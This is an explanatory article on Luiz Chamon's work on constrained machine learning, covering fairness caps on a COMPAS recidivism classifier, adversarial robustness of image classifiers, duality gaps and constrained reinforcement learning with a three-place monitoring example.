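# Luiz Chamon's case for building safe machine learning from explicit requirements

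## The argument, with a recidivism predictor as the first example

Constrained learning is a way of training machine-learning models under explicit limits. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on a body of data. Constrained learning does the same, but considers only models that keep some other measured quantity at or below a stated number. That quantity might be how often a robot collides with something, or how far a predictor's treatment of one group departs from its treatment of everyone. Statisticians have used constraints of this kind since Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's work on hypothesis tests in 1933. They are much harder to impose on neural networks, and the applied mathematician Luiz Chamon has worked since his doctorate on when and how this can be done.

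Chamon studied electrical engineering at the University of São Paulo, received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2020, and held research posts at Berkeley and Stuttgart. He now teaches at École polytechnique in France and, according to the school's *Meet Sonia Vanier and Luiz Chamon, Specialization Directors*, also helps direct a master's programme in trustworthy AI.

### What standard training asks for

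Chamon has given talks titled "Learning under requirements" since at least 2022, and they start from ordinary engineering. In the 2024 slides, requirements govern every stage of a design cycle: the data, the model and the setting in which the system will run. Machine learning is meant to shorten that cycle by going from data to a working system with little human intervention. But standard training has no natural place for requirements, because it takes in only examples and one measure of error.

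In symbols, let f be a model with adjustable parameters θ, and let the data be N examples, each an input xₙ with its correct answer yₙ. A loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training then solves

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₙ Loss(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula contains nothing about groups, collisions or tampering, so a model that comes out biased or unsafe has not malfunctioned. Chamon writes on one slide that "Learning is doing exactly what we asked for", and he proposes stating further requirements explicitly.

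### Penalties and constraints

The usual way to ask for more is a penalty. The designer picks a quantity that measures violations of the requirement, multiplies it by a fixed weight w, and adds it to the loss:

minimise over θ: average loss + w × average violation

A constraint keeps the two apart:

minimise over θ: average loss, subject to average violation ≤ c

The threshold c is in the same units as the requirement. If the violation is a difference between two rates, c = 0.01 sets a limit of one percentage point. To find out what a weight of 0.01 does, someone has to train the model and measure the difference.

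Chamon's central objection to penalties, made with Paternain and colleagues in *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020), is that the weight typically has no straightforward relation to the property the designer wants, and that there may be no weight that produces an acceptable model. Suppose, as an invented example, that training can reach only three models. Model A has a loss of 0.30 and a disparity between groups of 0.20, model B has 0.36 and 0.10, and model C has 0.40 and no disparity. A designer who will accept a disparity of up to 0.10 wants B. Training with a penalty minimizes the loss plus w times the disparity, where w is the weight. B never has the lowest total, because it beats A only when w is above 0.6 and beats C only when w is below 0.4. Any weight under 0.5 produces A, which breaks the limit, and any weight over 0.5 produces C, which gives up more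 accuracy than the limit requires.

This difficulty doesn't arise in convex problems, roughly those where the loss surface is a single bowl, because each threshold has a matching weight. But training a neural network is not a convex problem. Chamon's method also uses a weight, called a multiplier, which the training procedure raises while the model violates the constraint and lowers while the model satisfies it with room to spare. A multiplier could get stuck between A and C in the same way. Chamon avoids this in his theorems by assuming a class of models rich enough to contain something close to a blend of A and C.

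The right weight also changes with the dataset, the model and the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss halves the relative effect of the penalty, even though the requirement is the same. So designers train a model, check the result, adjust the weights and train again. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) calls this a time-consuming process of trial and error that may not produce a model that meets the requirement. The number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of requirements, and ten candidate weights for each of five requirements make 100,000 combinations.

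The slides also object that classical learning theory does not cover a penalised model's violation of the requirement on new data. The theory guarantees that the quantity a model minimised in training will be about as low on new examples. With a penalty, that quantity is the sum of the loss and the penalty, while a regulator or a user would care about the violation alone.

These objections are strong when a law or specification sets the threshold, but weaker otherwise. The 2020 paper concedes that the difference between weights and thresholds matters less if designers obtain both from data, though a threshold remains easier to interpret. In one of their tests, on image classification, Chamon and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error.

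### The recidivism predictor

COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool that US courts use when deciding whether to detain or release a defendant before trial. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (2024) explains this use and notes that predicting recidivism at all is contentious. The news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants whom the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, and fairness researchers have used the records as a benchmark ever since. They usually train a new classifier on them to predict who will reoffend within two years, rather than test COMPAS itself.

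Chamon and colleagues did this in 2021 with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability. They sorted defendants into four groups (African-American, Caucasian, Hispanic and Other) and minimised prediction error subject to one cap per group:

share of the group predicted to reoffend ≤ share of all defendants predicted to reoffend + 0.01

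A share of yes-or-no predictions changes in jumps, which training by gradual adjustment can't handle, so they replaced each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve during training.

| | Recorded in the data | Predicted, no constraint | Predicted, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 45.5% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| African-American | 52.3% | 52.2% | 1.5 points above average |
| Caucasian | 39.1% | 24.1% | 39.8% |

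Without the constraint, the classifier flagged African-Americans at almost exactly their recorded rate and Caucasians far below theirs. Adding the constraint removed most of that gap. On test data, the African-American rate was still 1.5 points above the average, while the constraint allowed one point, so it held only approximately for new people.

Constraining the classifier reduced its accuracy only slightly. The unconstrained classifier was right 68.5% of the time on the test set, and the paper describes the constrained one as having essentially the same accuracy. Chamon's slides give 68% and 67%, respectively.

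Accuracy doesn't show which group the errors fall on or how the classifier uses race, though. The unconstrained classifier had an inflated rate of false negatives (people it clears who do reoffend) among Caucasians, while the constrained one had an inflated rate among African-Americans. Chamon and colleagues report this and also examined how the constrained model met its requirement. In the unconstrained model, being African-American raised a person's estimated chance of reoffending by almost 30%. In the constrained model, it lowered the chance by 40%. The classifier met a limit on group rates by giving race a large weight in the opposite direction, so two defendants with identical records get different scores according to race.

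As a reason for some correction, the authors suggest that the higher African-American rate in the arrest data may reflect how the data were collected. If so, accuracy on those data is a doubtful measure of both classifiers. A constraint can offset this kind of distortion only if someone already suspects it and can estimate its size.

### When the rates must be equal

The cap in that experiment limits how far a group's rate can rise above the overall rate, but not how far it can fall below it. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, is stricter because it requires each group's rate to equal the overall rate. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory to equality requirements like this one.

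Equality can't be treated as a cap with c set to zero, because the earlier guarantees assume that some model satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and an equality leaves no room. Requiring the squared difference to be at most zero has the same problem. A designer can instead allow the difference to be anywhere between −ε and +ε, but then has to choose ε without knowing how it will change the solution, and a very small ε can make the problem numerically unstable. Barthakur and Chamon keep the equality and let its multiplier be negative or positive, so that training can push a group's rate up or down. Their guarantee needs stronger assumptions. The problem must stay solvable when the targets shift slightly in any direction, and the error bound now depends on how smoothly the model responds to changes in its parameters.

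They tested this on 6,172 COMPAS records, split at random ten times into training and test sets, and measured disparity as the highest group rate minus the lowest. The equality version reached the lowest disparity. A band of ε = 0.0001 did about as well, while a band of 0.01, the one-point allowance used in the 2021 cap, gave a noticeably different result. The practical gain over a very narrow band is therefore modest, since the designer just has one fewer number to choose. The larger gain is in the theory, which previously did not cover equalities.

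A designer can also use equality constraints to set the rate itself, for instance by requiring the classifier to flag exactly half of every group. Prescribed rates of 10% and 90% produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same answer. A rate of 50% matched the test accuracy of demographic parity, with similar disparities between groups, so accuracy does not help to choose between the two. They are different policies for the people being classified, because the parity classifier kept its overall rate close to that of the unconstrained model, which was about 38% in the 2021 experiment.

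### Which kind of fairness

A more basic objection to the recidivism example is that definitions of fairness conflict. A predictor that made no mistakes would flag 52.3% of African-American defendants and 39.1% of Caucasian ones, because those are the recorded rates, and so would break the one-point cap by a wide margin. It would satisfy equal opportunity, another common definition, which requires the classifier to catch the same share of actual reoffenders in every group. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) applies that definition to the same records. As long as recorded rates differ, anyone who requires parity has to accept some errors and decide who will bear them.

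Chamon's own papers contain a second conflict. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) trained a small neural network on the COMPAS data under a different requirement, that changing a person's recorded race or sex should not change the prediction. Without constraints, switching race between African-American and Caucasian changed 10.9% of predictions, and switching sex changed 21.4%. With constraints, both figures fell to zero, and accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.9%. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024), which Chamon co-wrote, also uses a requirement of this type. The 2021 classifier, however, equalised group rates by relying heavily on race, which the 2020 requirement forbids. Both experiments met their own requirements and lost only about one or two points of accuracy, but each classifier is unfair by the other's standard.

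An optimiser cannot settle this, and Chamon does not suggest that it can. He and Ribeiro write that their goal is "not to litigate the merit of any fairness metrics". They add that models trained under constraints are not necessarily safe or fair, and that the policies that determine the requirements can be a source of bias.

A constraint does record the choice of measure, groups and threshold before training, so a court or a defendant's lawyer could dispute it. A weight of 0.4 on a fairness penalty gives them much less to dispute. Constraints can also reveal that requirements are incompatible, because no model satisfies them all, whereas minimizing a weighted sum still returns some compromise. The multipliers indicate which requirements are hard to meet. When Chamon and Ribeiro imposed thirteen invariance requirements on the COMPAS data, the hardest to meet were those that covered changes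 to both sex and race, above all between African-American and Caucasian defendants. This information can help someone decide what to require, but it does not determine what they ought to require.

### How the claim has changed

Chamon has stated the general claim with varying strength. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Constrained Learning And Inference* (2021), he argued that the scale of modern systems makes it infeasible to tune their behaviour by hand. In the abstract of a 2022 Caltech lecture, *Learning Under Requirements*, he proposed moving from an "objective-centric" to a "constraint-driven" way of learning. In an abstract for a 2023 event at Stuttgart, also titled *Learning under requirements*, he kept that contrast and described the method more plainly as "a practical learning tool".

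Chamon opens his slides by claiming that constrained learning is "the right way" to learn under requirements. At the end of the same talk, he strikes out "the right" and writes "a good tool". The title page is dated 10 March 2024, but he cites a paper from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and gives his École polytechnique address, so the year should probably be 2025.

In December 2025 Chamon gave a keynote, *The 5 W's and H of constrained learning*, at a workshop of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. In the abstract he calls the method "a key tool" for trustworthy systems and looks forward to "engineered intelligence that explicitly does what we want". The softer wording of the slides fits the recidivism results better. That classifier came close to the group rates its designers had specified, but it did so by scoring people according to their race, which no constraint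 ruled out.

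## An image classifier that must withstand tampering

A neural network can label photographs accurately and still fail on copies that look identical to a person. Someone who knows the network can calculate small changes to each pixel that increase its error. Chamon and colleagues trained a network that labelled 85.4% of test images correctly. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range cut the network's accuracy to below 15%.

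As a constrained problem, the task is

minimise over θ: average loss on ordinary images, subject to average loss on attacked images ≤ c

For each image, the attacked loss is the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause. Nobody can reliably find that maximum for a neural network, so researchers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. PGD can miss the worst alteration, so the violation measured during training may be lower than the true one.

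### DALE and its rivals

The simplest defence is adversarial training, which minimises the loss on attacked images alone and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. TRADES, a 2019 method, adds a penalty for attacked images to the ordinary loss.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) proposed a constrained method called DALE in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*. DALE swaps the objective and the constraint in the problem above. It minimises the attacked loss while keeping the ordinary loss at or below a threshold ρ, so the requirement is good performance on ordinary images. In his slides, Chamon presents DALE's results under the version above, which limits the attacked loss. Both versions trade off the same two losses.

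DALE also generates attacks differently. Keeping the loss on an image below some level for every possible alteration amounts to infinitely many constraints, each with its own multiplier. Robey and colleagues proved that these multipliers form a probability distribution that gives more weight to the alterations with the highest loss. DALE therefore samples alterations from an approximation of this distribution instead of searching for the single worst one. It does this by adding random noise to steps like those of PGD.

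The test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a network of moderate size. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, and the final attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). According to his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey ran the experiments alone and worked out the theory with Chamon.

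| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, weight fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, weight fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

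These results are from 2021. By 2024, much larger networks trained on millions of generated images were correctly classifying more than 70% of attacked images, with alterations of the same size and stronger attacks.

With ρ at 0.8, DALE beat TRADES by 4.3 points on ordinary images and by half a point on attacked ones. The last two rows come from runs in which Robey and colleagues fixed the weight on the ordinary loss at one of ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. They conclude that DALE's robustness depends on updating the weight during training, but their results support this only in part. A fixed weight of 0.1 practically matched TRADES on attacked images and beat it by almost six points on ordinary ones. It also beat DALE at ρ = 0.5 on both measures. So most of the advantage over TRADES probably comes from something other than updating the weight, perhaps the new way of sampling attacks. Updating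 the weight did produce the highest accuracy on attacked images, but that accuracy was still rising as the fixed weight fell to 0.1, the lowest value tried.

The threshold is also less meaningful here than the one-point cap in the recidivism example. Users care about the share of images the network labels correctly, so nobody would ask for an average loss of at most 0.8. Finding the ρ that gives 85% accuracy still requires training the network, much as choosing a penalty weight does.

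### How dual learning works

Both DALE and the recidivism classifier come from dual learning, which repeats a short loop. It starts with the multiplier λ at zero and then

1. trains the model to minimise average loss + λ × (average violation − c);
2. measures the average violation of the resulting model;
3. updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured violation − c)).

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier reacts, and the maximum with zero stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

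The theorems assume that the first step finds a nearly optimal model every time. That would take too much computation for a large network, so in practice training makes one pass through the data before each update. The convergence guarantee then does not apply, although Chamon and colleagues report good results.

Chamon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the limit on the attacked loss, as in the problem at the start of this section. In one run, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. The requirement dominated training at first and hardly affected it by the end, which no fixed weight can reproduce. They suggest that the high early multiplier moved the network to a region where ordinary training also gives fairly robust models. To check, they continued training the constrained network on the ordinary loss alone. It lost some robustness but stayed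 more robust than a network trained on that loss from a random start.

The constrained networks were considerably more robust than the ordinary network and more accurate on ordinary images than adversarially trained networks. Training the constrained networks could take two to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training, depending on how hard the constraint was to satisfy.

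### Three models and the duality gap

Dual learning still minimises a weighted sum in every round, so it can have the same problem as a penalty. In a new example with three models, model A has a loss of 0 and a violation of 1, model B has a loss of 0.6 and a violation of 0.5, and model C has a loss of 1 and a violation of 0. The threshold c is 0.5.

B is the best single model that satisfies the constraint. But B beats A only if the weight is at least 1.2, and it beats C only if the weight is at most 0.8, so no fixed weight selects it. With η = 0.6, dual learning goes as follows.

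| Round | λ | Model chosen | Violation − c | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | A | +0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | C | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | A | +0.5 | 1.2 |

From then on the multiplier alternates between 0.9 and 1.2, and the procedure alternates between A and C, never choosing B. Yet the average violation of A and C is 0.5, which meets the threshold, and their average loss is 0.5, which is lower than B's loss of 0.6. A system could achieve these averages by picking A or C with equal probability for each image.

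The best single model that satisfies the constraint has a loss of 0.6, while the multiplier method reaches a value of 0.5. The difference between them, 0.1, is the duality gap.

A richer set of models can close the gap. Suppose the set also contained a model D that behaved like the mixture, with a loss of 0.5 and a violation of 0.5. D would be the best feasible model, and the gap would vanish. A large network can come close to D by averaging the outputs of A and C. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average of theirs. The network could also answer like A on some images and like C on the rest. Chamon and colleagues use this second method for non-convex losses. It requires that no single input carries a noticeable share of the probability. Neural networks approximately satisfy the richness condition, and larger ones come closer.

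### The guarantee and its assumptions

Chamon and colleagues bounded this gap in early 2020 for convex losses and later extended the result to non-convex ones. In the later version, the best loss under the constraints and the value that dual learning reaches differ, with high probability, by at most

(1 + Δ) × (Mν + ζ)

Here ν measures how far the model class is from containing every mixture of its members, and M is how quickly the losses can change with the model's outputs. The sampling error ζ typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. Δ is the largest total of the multipliers, and it grows when the requirements are demanding. By the same theorem, at least one of the models with the lowest weighted loss has a violation of at most c + ζ on new data.

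The result assumes that the losses are bounded and continuous, and that averages on the training data are close to the true averages for all models at once. It also assumes that the class is rich, as above, and that some model satisfies every constraint with room to spare. This margin limits how large the multipliers can get. If the highest possible loss is 1 and some model beats every threshold by 0.1, the multipliers add up to at most 10.

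A larger network lowers ν but needs more data to keep ζ small. A stricter threshold raises Δ, which magnifies both errors. A designer with little data may therefore have to relax the requirement as well as simplify the model.

The classifier's guarantee covers only the kind of alterations used in training. Chamon and colleagues trained with a quick 5-step attack and tested with a 50-step attack with 10 restarts, keeping the worst result. In their experiments the classifier was also robust to the stronger attack, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

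### Can every learnable class learn under constraints?

Learning theorists call a class of models probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if enough examples make it very likely that training finds a model close to the best in the class. Chamon and Ribeiro defined a constrained counterpart, PACC, in which the model must also approximately satisfy the constraints on new data. They proposed minimising the training loss subject to the same constraints on the training data. According to their 2020 abstract, every PAC-learnable class is also PACC learnable, but Chamon says in his later slides that PAC learnability does not imply PACC learnability.

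A counterexample in the 2023 journal version of *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* explains the change. The class has only two models, with true losses of 1/16 and 1/8. Both satisfy two constraints, but the better model is exactly at both limits. In any finite sample, random error pushes it slightly over one limit or the other, and the rule rejects it. The rule therefore always returns the worse model, whose loss is twice as high, no matter how much data is used.

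The obvious repair is to loosen the thresholds slightly on the training data. This would meet the 2020 definition, which only required the loss to be at most slightly above the best feasible loss. The 2023 definition also excludes losses far below the best feasible loss, and a model that barely breaks the constraint may have such a loss. The later negative statement therefore reflects both a stricter definition and the error in the original rule.

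The positive result requires the assumptions of the previous section. The counterexample violates one of them, because neither model meets the requirements with any margin. Chamon's slides describe constrained learning under these assumptions as "essentially as hard as unconstrained learning". However, the result is only "near-PACC", because the error from ν remains no matter how much data there is.

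*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) identifies a further limit, which is that the number of examples needed depends on the data distribution, because the distribution affects how much room a constraint leaves. A PAC guarantee normally gives one number that works for every distribution. The paper argues that the earlier constrained results cannot do this, even though their definitions are worded as if they could.

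They remove the fixed error in the loss by letting the class of models grow with the data, using kernel models, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. They cannot always remove the error in the constraints. In non-convex problems, the best multiplier guarantees only that an average over several models satisfies the constraints. In the three-model example, this is because models A, C and D tie for the lowest weighted loss when λ is 1, even though A breaks the limit. Rahimi and colleagues prove that the constraint error vanishes in well-behaved problems, under an additional condition on how the trained models behave as the data grow.

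### Fixed weights, oscillation and the last model

Some researchers outside Chamon's group also favor constraints. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met. They work in Montreal and have collaborated with some of Chamon's co-authors.

In one test by Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. The constrained classifier was right 84% of the time, against 74% for the penalised classifier closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a weight that works, so the test shows that the constrained method is easier to tune.

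They also repeated an earlier experiment in which a network had to work without half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, while a constrained method needs one. Their constrained runs took about 2% to 5% longer than penalised ones. The added time can be much greater on other problems, as with the image classifier, which needed extra passes through the data.

The image classifier, though, is a weak case for constraints by their own criterion. They accept that a penalty may suit a stand-in quantity with no clear threshold, and average loss under attack is such a quantity.

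Ramirez and colleagues also construct a problem that no fixed weight solves. Ordinary dual learning fails on it too, because for any multiplier the weighted sum is smallest at one of the two ends of the range, while the solution lies between them. The procedure jumps back and forth between the ends, as it does between A and C.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network on the COMPAS records under several fairness constraints. Even after accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the remaining rounds. So a designer who stops training at an arbitrary round cannot expect the model to satisfy every constraint.

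One remedy is to store the models from many rounds and pick one at random for each prediction. This is the mixture of A and C, and it has a guarantee. It also needs a lot of storage and makes decisions harder to explain, since a defendant's score would depend partly on a random draw.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro show that a rich enough class of models makes this unnecessary if the main loss is strongly convex in the model's outputs and other conditions hold. Averaging the outputs of A and C then gives a strictly lower loss than the average of their losses. If D had a loss of 0.45 instead of 0.5, training at λ = 1 would select D alone, which meets the limit. In their experiment, the last model did about as well as the random choice, and its violations shrank by up to a factor of ten as the network became richer. But the bound allows a small violation, so a designer still has to check the final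 model on data not used in training.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the multiplier's movements and show that this solves their constructed problem. An equivalent method, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a squared term for the distance from the threshold. In the three-model example with λ at 1, adding (violation − c)² gives A and C totals of 0.75 each and B a total of 0.6. B has the lowest total, and because its violation equals the threshold, the multiplier stops changing. *AL-CoLe* (2025) gives a learnability guarantee for this approach, with an error that depends on sample size and the multipliers but has no term for the richness of the class. Rahimi and colleagues object that such guarantees need more restrictive conditions. The squared term also has a weight to tune, and in this example B has the lowest total only if that weight is above 0.4.

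## An agent that must divide its time between two places

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time.

A designer with several requirements usually gives each one its own reward and combines the rewards in a weighted sum. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Calvo-Fullana, Paternain, Chamon and others co-wrote, describes a simple task that an agent cannot learn this way, whatever the weights. A journal version followed in 2024.

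In the monitoring problem, an agent moves among three places, R0, R1 and R2. It must spend at least a third of its time at R1 and at least a third at R2, and should otherwise be at R0 as much as possible. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can stay or go back to R0.

The solution is easy to find by hand. If the agent always chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place. No policy does better, because the two requirements take up two-thirds of the time.

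### Why no weights work

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at R0, λ₁ for each step at R1 and λ₂ for each step at R2. To score a policy as dual learning does, subtract the thresholds:

score = share of time at R0 + λ₁ (share at R1 − 1/3) + λ₂ (share at R2 − 1/3)

For fixed weights, the subtracted thirds do not change which policy is best.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | What the best-scoring agent does | Its score |
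|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Returns to R0 every second step | 0.417 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Alternates between R0 and R1 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 1 | Anything | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | Stays at R1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 2 | Stays at R1 or stays at R2 | 0.667 |

When both weights are below 1, R0 gives the highest reward and the agent spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two regions. When the weights differ, the agent never visits the region with the lower weight. When they are equal and above 1, the agent gains nothing by leaving the region it first reaches, because it would have to pass through R0, where the reward is lower. When both are exactly 1, every step gives the same reward, so the right policy gets the highest score, but so does staying in R1 forever.

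More elaborate rewards don't help either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that when a problem has a single reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that the agent always makes the same move in the same place. An agent following such a policy always leaves R0 in the same direction and never reaches the other region. Therefore, for any reward based on places and moves, some policy that fails the task scores at least as well as the one that succeeds.

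In the talk abstract *Safe Learning for Dynamical Systems and Control*, Paternain (2023) writes that examples like this "are not contrived". This one has only three places, but the failure has a general cause. Constrained problems often require random choices, which are never necessary with a single reward.

### A gap of zero, and still no policy

Two years earlier, the same four researchers had proved a theorem that seems to contradict this. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the constrained problem and its weighted version are equivalent, assuming that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every requirement by some margin.

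The proof describes each policy by the share of time it gives to every combination of situation and action. For any two policies, there is a third that achieves any chosen blend of their shares. The total reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so the problem is linear in them, although it is not convex in the policy itself. The image classifier needed a rich class of models to close the gap, but an agent that may use any policy can already achieve every blend. If the policy is a neural network, a gap remains, and it shrinks as the network gets better at approximating arbitrary policies.

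The lowest value in the table's last column, 0.333, occurs when both weights are 1. It equals the largest share of time the agent can spend at R0 while meeting its requirements, so the duality gap is zero here too, although the 2019 proof covers rewards that count for less the later they arrive, not long-run averages. A designer who has found these weights knows how well the best policy does but not which policy it is, because every policy scores the same at those weights, as models A, C and D did in the earlier example.

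Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every policy that solves the original problem is among the highest-scoring policies at the right weights. Ordinary dual learning approaches the solution if only one policy has the top score, but if several do, picking out the right one can be as hard as the original problem.

### Making the multipliers part of the state

An agent with a memory could do without random choices. The timetable R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, repeated forever, also gives each place a third of the time. To follow it, the agent has to remember which region it visited last and how long it has stayed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply a memory that works for any such problem, by letting the agent see the multipliers:

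1. During training, present the agent with many combinations of situation and multiplier values.
2. Use any standard reinforcement learning method to train one policy that maximises the weighted reward for whatever multipliers it sees.
3. In operation, start the multipliers at zero and let the agent act for a fixed number of steps, a rollout.
4. Update the multipliers as in dual learning, using the rewards from that rollout, and return to step 3.

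These updates continue for as long as the agent operates, even though it is no longer learning. The multipliers track how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement, and the policy responds to their values.

In the monitoring problem, when both multipliers are below 1, the agent alternates between R0 and whichever region has the higher multiplier. Over several rollouts, each region gets about a quarter of the time, which is too little, so both multipliers rise. When one passes 1, the agent stays in that region for a whole rollout and the multiplier drops again. Eventually the agent alternates in about two-thirds of rollouts and stays in one region for the rest, so R0 and the two regions each get a third of the time.

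The guarantee for this procedure depends on three stated assumptions: some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin, each reward stays within a distance B of its threshold, and each rollout gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages. An appendix replaces the last assumption with long enough rollouts and a further technical condition. The policy must also be the best one for every multiplier value that arises, but a trained network can only approximate that policy.

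Under these assumptions, the long-run averages meet every threshold with probability one. This holds for each individual run. An agent that tossed a coin once and then stayed at R1 or R2 forever would meet both requirements on average across many runs, but would fail in every one of them. For the main reward, the expected long-run average is at least

P* − ηB²/2

where P* is the best value any policy can reach under the constraints and η is the step size of the multiplier update. A smaller step brings the agent closer to the optimum but makes it slower to respond. In the monitoring problem the multipliers need about 12/η rollouts to climb from zero to 1. That is 24 rollouts at a step size of 0.5 and 1,200 at 0.01, and the agent neglects both regions in the meantime.

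Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the three-place problem for 1,000 rollouts of ten steps. The agent spent a third of its time at R1 overall, although at any moment its policy was either to leave R1 at once or never to leave. They compared this with a primal-dual method, which keeps adjusting a single policy as the multipliers change. That method also met the requirement on average, but it had to relearn its behaviour at every switch. Once, the multiplier passed 1 at around rollout 382,000, but the policy did not change until around 390,000. The two runs used very different step sizes, so the length of the delay is not very informative, but their own method had no delay.

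A larger test used a square area with four regions, which the agent had to occupy for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements. The task was easier in one way, because the requirements left half the agent's time free. It also had no main reward, so it did not test how close the method comes to the optimum.

### What one reward can express

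Other researchers have found similar limits without starting from constraints. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend on the current situation and action but not on the history. The researchers defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each definition, they found tasks that no such reward captures.

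One of Abel and colleagues' cases, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) revisits, has two situations and two actions. The acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each situation. A reward that makes both of these policies optimal must make the two actions equally good everywhere, so the unacceptable policies are optimal too. Abel and colleagues considered only deterministic policies, so their theorem does not cover the monitoring problem, but in both cases the reward fails because it ties acceptable policies with unacceptable ones.

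Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also guide it towards a good choice among the rest. They prove that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can too. "Maximise one reward, subject to a threshold on another" can almost never be reproduced this way. Below the threshold only the constrained reward matters, and above it only the main one does, while a weighted sum trades them off at the same rate throughout. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which all policies meet the threshold, none exceeds it, or the two rewards rank policies identically. A designer may not care how the reward ranks bad policies, so this is a weaker objection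 to weights than the monitoring problem, where even the top of the ranking is wrong.

Chamon and three co-authors drew the general conclusion in a 2024 tutorial at AAAI, a large AI conference. Their summary calls constrained reinforcement learning "strictly more expressive than its unconstrained counterpart". This holds if both use the same description of the agent's situation, because any single-reward problem is a constrained problem with no constraints, while the monitoring problem can't be written with a single reward.

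One fixed reward can be enough if the agent's state includes more information. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) added the running total of violations to the state. Their reward for each step is the main reward minus the change in a penalty on that total. The method uses no multipliers, and its reward function never changes.

They also say how fast the method works, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not. With high probability, the total violation and the shortfall in the main reward grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Running four times as long therefore roughly halves the average violation that the bound allows. The theorem applies to a finite number of situations and a single constraint, and the designer must know in advance how much room that constraint leaves. The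 monitoring problem has two constraints, so the theorem as it stands does not cover it.

This narrows the case against single rewards, because a single reward fails in the monitoring problem only when the agent has no memory. It doesn't affect the case for stating requirements explicitly, since Yu and colleagues still need a measured quantity and a threshold to compute the running total.

### What an average permits

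A requirement on a long-run average doesn't restrict when violations happen. An agent could spend one month at R1 and the next at R2 and still meet its requirements. The method of Yu and colleagues also lets an agent build up credit, so that after a long period without violations it can break the constraint for a while without penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues limit this credit by keeping the multipliers from falling below zero.

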